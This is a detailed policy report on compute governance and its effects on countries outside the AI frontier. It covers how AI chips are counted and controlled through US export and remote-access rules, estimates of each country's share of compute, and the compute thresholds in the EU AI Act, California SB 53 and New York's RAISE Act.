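# How compute governance affects countries outside the AI frontier

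## What compute is and how governments control it

Compute governance is the use of law and public policy on computing hardware to influence who can build and run artificial intelligence (AI), and on what terms. Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few organisations able to build them. Most of these organisations are in the United States or China, and the American government writes most of the rules about where the best chips may go. Every other country is a non-leading state, whether it is a rich American ally, a host of data centres for foreign companies, or a country with hardly any AI chips. The United States and China aim their rules mainly at each other, but those rules affect all non-leading states, in quite different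 ways.

### Training, inference and the chips they need

An AI model such as a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with instructions for combining them with an input. To train a model, the developer runs text or other data through it, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens (word fragments). In inference, the trained model computes an answer from an input.

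Training a frontier model occupies tens of thousands of chips for months. Answering a single query, known as inference, takes seconds, but inference continues for as long as people use the model and grows with the number of users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites company estimates, now at least five years old, that put inference at 80 to 90% of AI workloads. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) adds that, within months, a widely used model can use more energy answering queries than it took to train. So a state that doesn't aim to train a frontier model still needs compute, its own or someone else's, as soon as its hospitals and firms want to use one.

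Training and inference need the same kind of chip because they use much the same arithmetic. Nearly all of it consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, repeated an enormous number of times. An AI chip does thousands of these steps in parallel. The H100, which Nvidia (2022) introduced for data centres, has 528 cores for this operation, along with very fast memory and high-speed links to neighbouring chips. For inference, the memory matters as much as the arithmetic. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing one copy of the model takes 13 chips. Newer chips outperform the H100, but analysts still use it as a unit. They convert other chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. Stanford HAI puts the world's stock at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents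 at the end of 2025.

### Why compute is easier to control than other inputs

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and sixteen co-authors from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI make the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. They compare compute with the data, algorithms and skilled people that an AI developer also needs. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy for almost nothing, and skilled people have civil liberties that limit how governments can control them. Chips are physical objects with four properties that, they argue, make them governable.

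Large AI data centres are easy to detect. By one estimate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and its building may cover several football fields. Governments can find such a site through construction permits, power connections and satellite images, but these show far less about what goes on inside. Most large data centres run ordinary computing as well as AI, and governments depend on operators to report which is which.

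Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever has a chip can keep others from using it. A developer must either own chips or rent them, and the owner of rented chips can cut off the developer's access. Algorithms can't be controlled this way. The US government, for example, tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, which makes it an open-weight model, whoever owns the chips that trained it can't keep others from using the model. Anyone with enough hardware can run it, and running one copy takes far less hardware than training did.

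An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent. But training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, as Sastry and colleagues concede, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. This doesn't show that the two models are equally capable overall, but a regulator who watched only the largest training runs would have missed Olmo.

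The last property is a concentrated supply chain, and the other three depend heavily on it. Nvidia, an American company, designs chips that account for over 60% of the world's AI compute; Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the leading designs. It relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. The chips' fast memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this supply chain with nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

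The argument shows that control is feasible so long as frontier AI needs large numbers of chips and few firms can make them. Belfield says the case would weaken if more compute stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to spread training over many scattered sites. Controls can also erode the concentration they rely on, because they give the excluded country a reason to build its own supply chain. Only whoever controls the chokepoint can restrict supply, so for countries such as Kenya or Poland, excludability means that someone else can cut them off. Sastry and colleagues note that a handful of mostly rich countries practise compute governance, and that relying on data centres that foreigners own or host exposes a state to price rises and political interference.

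### Units and conversions

Laws and export rules use two easily confused measures of compute: the amount of computation used to train a model and the speed at which a chip can compute.

The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a language model of the usual design, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

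The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about twice as many operations, or four more. In guidelines for model developers, the European Commission (2025) accepts estimates made this way from the model's architecture. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Training it took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula. At the top of the scale, a trillion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens make 10^26 FLOP.

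The Commission also accepts estimates from the hardware side, which multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and their utilisation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves; the rest goes in waiting for memory and for other chips. An H100's peak is about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion, but that figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. At 40% utilisation, one H100 therefore does about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, and

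10^26 FLOP ≈ 70 million H100-hours ≈ 10,000 H100s running for about 290 days

A company with 100,000 such chips would need 29 days, and the world's whole stock would take about four hours if anyone could link it together.

American export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). The definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

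TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

The TPP formula includes a factor of two because a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does on manufacturers' datasheets. The formula also includes bit length because a chip can run faster by using shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits, so its TPP is about 15,800 in both cases. The rule ignores sparsity and uses the highest score when a chip's score varies with bit length.

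TPP measures speed, so a TPP limit does not restrict what a customer may build given enough time. A US rule of November 2026 sets one of its thresholds at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, about a year to reach 10^25, and four days to reach 10^23.

### Three instruments

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies to a model or its developer. It doesn't restrict the chips themselves, but requires the company to notify a regulator, test its model or publish safety plans. Governments use compute because a developer can estimate it before training, whereas governments often learn what a model can do only after training has finished. In the European Union, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. The developer has two weeks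 to tell the Commission's AI Office, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Another legal guide, Chambers' *Navigating the EU's AI Act*, notes that these duties apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The EU has this leverage over foreign developers because its market is large, so a small country could copy the law and still have less leverage over a developer in California.

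Export controls apply when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, applies the most important ones. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled class, and an H100's TPP is more than three times that. The seller needs a government licence to export such a chip to many destinations or to re-export it from another country. American jurisdiction extends to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a Brazilian data centre can need US approval even if it never enters the United States. The bureau can refuse licences, attach conditions to them, or ration chips by country, as it planned to do under a January 2025 rule that it never enforced. The Dutch government also licenses exports of ASML's chipmaking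 machines, which affects who can make advanced chips.

Rules on remote access address a gap in export controls. A company that may not buy a chip can rent one in another country and use it over a network, without any hardware moving. The US government issued a rule in November 2026 to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop buyers from getting round the limits on physical shipments. The bureau applies the rule through export licences, but data-centre operators do much of the daily work, since they have to find out who their customers are and where the customers' parent companies have their headquarters. Hosted models raise a similar issue, because users reach them over a network while the developer or a cloud company keeps the weights.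 The developer often decides which countries to serve, with or without a government rule.

### Four positions a non-leading state can hold

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each supply something that nobody can quickly replace. This gives them influence over how controls work, because American chip rules are less effective if Dutch machines or Korean memory still reach the customers those rules target. Their companies also lose sales when controls close a large market.

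Wealthy allies such as the United Kingdom and Canada buy large quantities of chips and cloud services but hold no comparable chokepoint. Their access depends on their place in the queue and on Washington's goodwill. Data-centre hosts such as Malaysia and Brazil offer land, electricity and network connections, but foreign companies may own the chips there and rent them to customers elsewhere. Many other states have almost no AI compute, and their people use hosted models on their phones or run open-weight models on whatever hardware they can rent. These categories overlap. South Korea, for example, supplies memory, buys Nvidia's chips, and in 2025 produced five of the notable models in Stanford HAI's count, more than any country except the United States and China.

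A ban on selling advanced chips to China affects these places differently. Korean memory makers lose business. A British cloud company may get its order sooner, because a very large buyer has left a market where even rich customers have waited months or years. A Malaysian data centre may gain Chinese tenants who can no longer buy the chips, until a rule on remote access bars them. A country with no data centres has no shipments to lose, but it may lose a cheap alternative to American services if Chinese developers train fewer open-weight models.

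Loosening the ban can leave fewer chips for other buyers, and not all of them are protected. When the US government set terms for some chip sales to China in January 2026, the conditions in the Federal Register required that these sales take no factory capacity from customers in the United States. That requirement did not cover buyers in other countries, such as Britain.

A rule can even treat companies in the same country differently. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a law firm's account of the November rule, reports that Malaysia is one of five countries that now need licences for advanced chips, but that buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

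## How compute is spread across countries

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips. Cloud companies treat the number at each site as a business secret and most governments publish little, so researchers estimate the numbers from company websites, press reports, sales data and customs records. The estimates all show the United States with the most advanced AI compute, but they differ on the size of its lead and include very little about countries ranked below China.

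### Location, ownership and chips

An analyst can assign a data centre to the country where it stands, to the home country of the company that owns or runs it, or to the country whose firms design its chips. Each of these countries' governments has some power over the site. The host state can inspect the building or cut its electricity. The operator's home state can give orders to the company. For example, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement can issue a warrant for data that an American company holds anywhere in the world. The chip designer's government can block the export of chips to the site.

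The United Arab Emirates' share of compute could vary widely depending on whether it is counted by location, by operator or by where the chips were designed. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments presented plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, makes a very rough estimate from the power supply that the finished campus would have 20 million H100-equivalents, more than Stanford HAI's figure for the whole world at the end of 2025. All of this compute would be Emirati if counted by location. G42, an Emirati company, is to build the campus, but several American companies are to help operate it and OpenAI is to use one gigawatt, so a count by operator would attribute much of the compute to the United States. A count by chip design would probably also favour the United States, because the most advanced chips are American designs.

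Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find the same split along the rest of the supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the positions they track, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one, and Vietnam hosts four. They caution that neither link amounts to government control.

Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on. For example, at one planned site in Texas, Oracle was to lease the cluster and pass it on to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI.

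### The Oxford censuses

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first attempt to map AI compute by location. They studied the public cloud, which any paying customer can rent, at six large providers: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. Customers of these companies must choose a cloud region, which is a group of connected data centres near a named city. In October 2023 the researchers used the providers' websites and customer interfaces to list every region and record which of five Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs) customers could rent there. The main three were the V100, released in 2017, the A100, released in 2020, and the H100, which was the newest at the time. The researchers also interviewed ten experts, three of them from cloud providers.

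They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from China. At least one of the chips was available in 101 regions across 30 countries. Of these 101, China had 27, the United States had 22 and all other countries combined had 52. The American regions had much better chips, though. Eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States and the ninth was in the Netherlands, while most Chinese regions relied on the V100.

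Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

- The "Compute North" hosts A100s or H100s, the chips most useful for training. Besides the United States and China it has 15 members, including Japan, the United Kingdom, Singapore and India.
- The "Compute South" has GPUs but nothing better than the V100, which may be too slow for training but is adequate for inference. Its 13 members include Brazil, Malaysia and South Africa, but also Switzerland and Taiwan.
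- The "Compute Desert" is every other country. None of the six providers rented out these chips there.

The three categories differ in how much power governments have to regulate AI. A Compute North government could require an audit before anyone trains a model on its territory. A Compute South government has less say over training but could decide which systems run locally. In the Compute Desert, people who want cloud AI use machines that are subject to another country's laws.

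The count treats a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with tens of thousands. The experts generally expected American regions to hold more chips, so the count probably understates the American lead. It also leaves out Google's own chips, private clusters and government machines. Finland falls into the Desert although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. The UAE was also in the Desert, with no GPUs in any of its three cloud regions.

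The figures for Africa and for poor countries are easy to misread. South Africa, the only African country in the census, had three regions, and only one offered GPUs, all of them V100s. A blank for Kenya or Nigeria means that six foreign companies rented out none of five chip models there; universities and local firms may own some. Lehdonvirta and colleagues, following the International Monetary Fund's classification, write that the Desert contains all lower-middle-income and low-income countries. That would be wrong under the World Bank's classification, because it put India in the lower-middle-income group in 2023, and India had three regions with GPUs, one of them with A100s.

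*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by the same three researchers, widened the census to nine providers. It found 225 cloud regions, 132 of which offered AI accelerators (a broader term for chips specialised for AI), in 33 countries. The rise from 30 countries to 33 can't be used as a growth rate, because the second census also covered more companies. In both censuses, most of the world's states had no such region.

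### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI tries to measure quantities of compute, using separate datasets for location, ownership and trade.

Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China had 15%. The dataset behind this estimate covered only 10 to 20% of global performance, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), though its compilers thought the overall distribution was broadly representative. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that by July 2026 a newer Epoch dataset of individual sites listed more than 60 very large data centres, open or under construction, with combined capacity equal to about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Three of these data centres were in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds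 because they include only verified systems.

American allies have little compute at this scale. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less compute than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. They know of no large operational AI cluster in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Yet all three countries are in Oxford's Compute North, which a country can enter with a single cloud region and a modest number of A100s.

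Ownership of compute is at least as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes the owners covered by these estimates, including the large American cloud companies, the developer xAI, and Chinese customers as a single group. The estimates don't include a separate ownership figure for countries such as Indonesia.

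*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap. The team searched public sources on 193 countries and recorded who operates the data-centre projects they found, 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They used investment as a stand-in for compute and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. American companies operate 18% of the projects, but these account for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects that sources describe as being for AI, the American share of value is 56%. Domestic operators account for 11% of the total value. The team could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, so the American share may well be higher. They also found Chinese operators in a smaller set of countries, including Ghana, Zambia and Senegal, for which the 2023 Oxford census records nothing.

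Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The estimate comes from Epoch's newest source, a database of chip imports that it updated in November 2026. Companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so Epoch can use customs records to trace where the chips go next, and it adds the chips that China makes itself. The American share is still rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the database, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026.

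Customs records show where chips were imported, but the chips can later be sent to another country. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling. If that is right, a count based on Malaysia's imports includes compute that now runs in China.

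### Why published shares differ

Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite a count by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, of the scientific supercomputers on the TOP500 list. China ranks first in that count. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate by the market-research firm Synergy Research Group that the United States has 54% of the world's compute capacity. This estimate is not specific to AI.

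| Source | What it counts | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2023 | Scientific supercomputers, by number | 25% | 32% |
| Lehdonvirta and colleagues, October 2023 | Cloud regions with GPUs | 22% | 27% |
| Synergy, 2025 | Compute capacity, AI or not | 54% | not given |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Performance of known AI clusters | about 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | AI compute supplied since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |

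Estimates of China's share differ mostly because they use different units. China has many machines and many cloud regions with weaker chips, so its share is larger when analysts count machines or regions than when they add up computing speed. The Taiwanese report gives China 18% of the world's AI chips but about 10% of the compute. A large part of the reason is the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to fit American export limits. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s. That conversion is based on arithmetic speed, and the H20 is slow at arithmetic but has very fast memory. ChinaTalk argues that the H20 may beat the H100 at inference, so the 10% figure probably understates China's ability to serve users.

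Smuggling makes China's share of the world's compute hard to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a stock of roughly 22 million. That is well above Stanford HAI's figure, so the total is uncertain too. China's legal purchases and domestic production come to about 1.2 million. Adding the smuggled chips brings its share at the end of 2025 to about 7% with the low estimate, 8 or 9% with the median, and 13% with the high one.

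The estimates also cover different periods. The 15% for China describes the clusters known in May 2025, while the 10% describes everything supplied over more than four years, so the difference doesn't show that export controls reduced China's share. For the United States, two separate methods give 72% and about 75%, which is good reason to trust a figure near these.

### Why compute concentrates

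Export controls partly explain China's limited access to advanced chips, but they hardly explain Brazil's. In the Oxford census, no Chinese cloud region offered the H100, which the United States barred from sale there. Brazil faced no such ban, yet its only cloud region with GPUs had the six-year-old V100.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues offer two explanations for this. New chips may reach the United States first because Nvidia is based there, and spread later, in which case the gap should narrow. The other explanation is demand combined with economies of scale. Large-scale training began in the United States, so cloud companies put their biggest clusters there. Developers elsewhere found that they could send training jobs to those clusters with little loss of performance, so foreign demand also helped pay for chips in the United States. Inference benefits more from nearby servers, because distance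 delays the responses of applications such as voice assistants. This would explain why older chips are more evenly spread. Legal limits on sending data abroad also keep some training local, perhaps in Japan, France and the United Kingdom. The ten interviews can suggest these mechanisms but can't measure their effects. The rising American share in Epoch's import data counts against the first explanation.

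Building compute clusters also requires capital. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put this year's spending on compute clusters by the largest American technology companies at about $670 billion, out of nearly $1 trillion worldwide. Few governments could match the spending of even one of these companies.

Cheap electricity gives energy-rich countries a smaller advantage in producing compute than many of them hope. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, models trade in compute among 85 countries. Chips make up most of the cost and sell at about the same price everywhere, so the cost of producing compute varies by only 12 to 20% between countries. Slightly higher interest rates, an unstable regulator or customers who don't trust the host country with their data can wipe out that advantage.

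Phillips-Robins and colleagues also find that electricity prices are secondary, but they find that how soon a site gets power matters most. In their financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, more than doubling its electricity price would. The United States and the UAE rank highest because large projects move fastest there, and Germany ranks last because its waits are longest. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth place, so the ranking, which reflects permits and grid queues in 2026, could look quite different in a few years. The two models are compatible, because a country has to persuade lenders and customers before anyone builds there and then connect the building quickly.

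Export controls may contribute to some of these causes. Waiting a year for a chip export licence after a building is finished does damage similar to that of a late grid connection, less whatever the owner saves by paying for the chips later. Lokshin lists geopolitical alignment among the things buyers want, and a lender may avoid a country whose chip supply depends on a decision in Washington. Controls can also increase compute in a third country. Malaysia had one region with V100s in 2023. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes American and Chinese technology giants investing billions of dollars in data centres there, in a boom that strains local resources and tests the limits of the American restrictions. Export controls probably account for some of the Chinese demand.

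### What it would take to attribute a change to a rule

If Malaysia adds fewer chips in 2027 than in 2026, the cause might be the American licensing rule of November 2026, a shortage of electricity, a cancelled project or a worldwide shortage of memory. Annual data on each country's share of compute isn't enough to determine which.

A researcher would need quarterly counts of installed chips by model, site, owner and user. The counts would have to begin well before the government announced the rule, because buyers who expect a restriction rush to order. Licence records would have to cover applications, decision dates, refusals and abandoned orders. For each delayed project, the researcher would also want to know when its power and financing were ready, because a missing licence doesn't delay a data centre that has no electricity yet. Governments already hold some of this data. Norway, for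 instance, requires data-centre operators to register and report basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

Even then, the researcher has to estimate what would have happened without the rule, usually by looking at similar countries that it didn't cover. This is harder than usual with chips because supply is limited, so chips that one country can't buy may go to another. Suppose countries A and B have 10,000 chips each, and factories can make only 15,000 more for the two of them. Without a rule, they would split the new chips equally and each reach 17,500. With a rule that restricts A, A reaches 15,000 and B reaches 20,000. A has 2,500 fewer chips than it would have had, but subtracting its total from B's gives 5,000, which is double the true loss.

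The November rule allows a closer comparison because it exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. American and Malaysian cloud companies in Malaysia share a grid, a regulator and many potential customers, so a gap that opened between them after November would be better evidence of the rule's effect than a gap between Malaysia and Thailand. The American companies are much richer and might have pulled ahead anyway, so a researcher would need several years of earlier data on both groups. Customers might also move from Malaysian companies to American ones nearby. Malaysian companies would then lose business because of the rule while the number of chips in Malaysia stayed the same, and an analyst who counted chips only by location would find no effect.

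## Compute thresholds in AI laws

Compute thresholds apply to models rather than chips, so a law passed in Brussels or Sacramento can bind a company in Seoul that already has all the chips it needs. The European Union, California and New York have each adopted such a threshold. Most developers in countries outside the AI frontier do not face the heaviest duties in these laws, but the EU's lower threshold covers more of them as training gets cheaper.

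### From a training plan to a fine

Suppose a company in Seoul plans to train a language model with 200 billion parameters on 7.5 trillion tokens and sell access to it in Europe. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. But the company also plans to use a model of the same size to generate 4 trillion tokens of private training text, and to keep only the best tenth. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count the compute used to generate such text, including the text they discard. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, which adds 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to about 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold.

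The company can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and generating synthetic text that anyone can download. If it uses distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, it can also leave out the compute that trained the larger model. The Commission accepts any estimation method accurate to within 30%.

The company has to make its estimate before the main training run. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to know early whether a model will pass the threshold. Once a company knows that its model will pass, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

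Passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The legal test is whether the model's capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission treats this as a moving standard. The Korean company could therefore submit benchmark forecasts to show that its model will be well behind the frontier. The company bears the burden of proof, it can't rely on safeguards it has added, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if that model is as capable as the leading ones or has a comparable impact.

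If the presumption stands, the company must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the weights and hardware from theft. Publishing the weights for free doesn't remove these duties.

A company outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it offers the model. The duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its powers to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order changes and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For any company with turnover below €500 million, the higher figure is €15 million, so a company with turnover of €50 million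 could be fined up to 30% of its turnover. The Commission can also ask for a model's recall from the EU market, which may worry a foreign company more than a fine if it has no European assets to seize.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that more than 30 providers received one. Checking the answers will be hard. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) summarises an open letter in which civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and say the EU should be able to verify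 claims about compute use. For a training run in Seoul, the Commission would have to rely on the company's records or on help from the Korean government.

### Companies that build on someone else's model

Many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The Commission counts a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of the 10^25 FLOP systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Most fine-tuning uses far less than either amount. A company that exceeds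 the limit on a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties, even if its own work used less than 10^25 FLOP.

A small company could also unexpectedly become responsible under EU law for a model it didn't train. If a developer clearly states that its model is not for the EU market, and a Vietnamese company builds an app on that model and sells the app in Germany, the European Commission treats the Vietnamese company as the model's provider. The company would owe all of a provider's duties, though it may know little about the model.

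### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and count later fine-tuning toward it.

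The two states then sort developers by revenue. A developer above the threshold is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A developer above the 10^26 threshold with less revenue need only publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and supported languages, and report critical safety incidents. The civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

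New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced this definition with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue test exempts a start-up that has raised a lot of money but sold little, and it would also exempt a foreign laboratory that relies on state subsidies, however many chips it has.

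The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate "in whole or in part" in New York. California's statute has no comparable clause. Large developers must register with a New York state office and pay a share of its costs. The law exempts academic research at accredited universities in New York but not at foreign universities. It defines a "person" to include only nongovernmental organisations, so it may not cover models trained by a foreign government's agency.

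| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Further test | Capabilities, if the developer contests | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties |
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
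| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The laws also differ on unreleased models. The EU's definition leaves out models in research or development before they reach the market. Huxiu calls this a structural gap, because the OpenAI models that broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026 were still in internal testing. The gap may be narrower than this suggests, because the Commission dates a model's life from the start of its main training run and treats some internal uses as placing the model on the market, such as when the company needs the model to provide a service to others. California and New York address internal use more directly, since large developers must normally send the state a summary of its risks every three months.

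### What it costs to reach a threshold

This table converts each threshold into H100-hours, again assuming 40% utilisation. The rental price of $2 an hour is an assumed round number, because prices vary with the contract.

| Training compute | Legal effect | H100-hours | Rent at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU's indicative line for a general-purpose model | 70,000 | $140,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk | 7 million | $14 million |
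| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York thresholds | 70 million | $140 million |

At $3 an hour per chip, the compute needed to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold would cost $21 million. That excludes staff, data and failed experiments, so a whole project costs considerably more.

The cost of reaching a threshold also depends on the developer's technique. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. An H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits, so a developer that trains at that precision reaches 10^25 FLOP for about $7 million at the same utilisation.

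### Developers and users in non-leading states

At these prices, a well-funded company in Canada or South Korea can afford to pass the EU threshold, but most cannot afford to pass the American ones. It is uncertain how many companies outside the United States and China have passed the EU threshold. Developers report their estimates to the Commission, which as of early September had not released the full list of companies it wrote to, according to Huxiu. Stanford HAI's count of notable models suggests the number is small, since even South Korea had only five in 2025, and a notable model may use far less than 10^25 FLOP.

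Developers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP still have some duties in the EU. A Brazilian start-up that spends $140,000 on a chatbot and sells it in the EU has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and appoint an EU representative. If the start-up releases the model under a free licence and makes no money from it, it doesn't need a representative or most of the documentation. Under the European Commission's interpretation, a company that charges commercial users doesn't qualify for this exemption, even if academics can use the model for free.

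People in other countries can benefit from these laws even if their own governments do nothing. If a developer fixes a dangerous flaw to satisfy the Commission and serves the same model everywhere, people in Nigeria get the fix too. The American laws may help foreign regulators more, because they require publication. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. A Kenyan official can read a Californian safety report online but has no right to see what a company tells the Commission.

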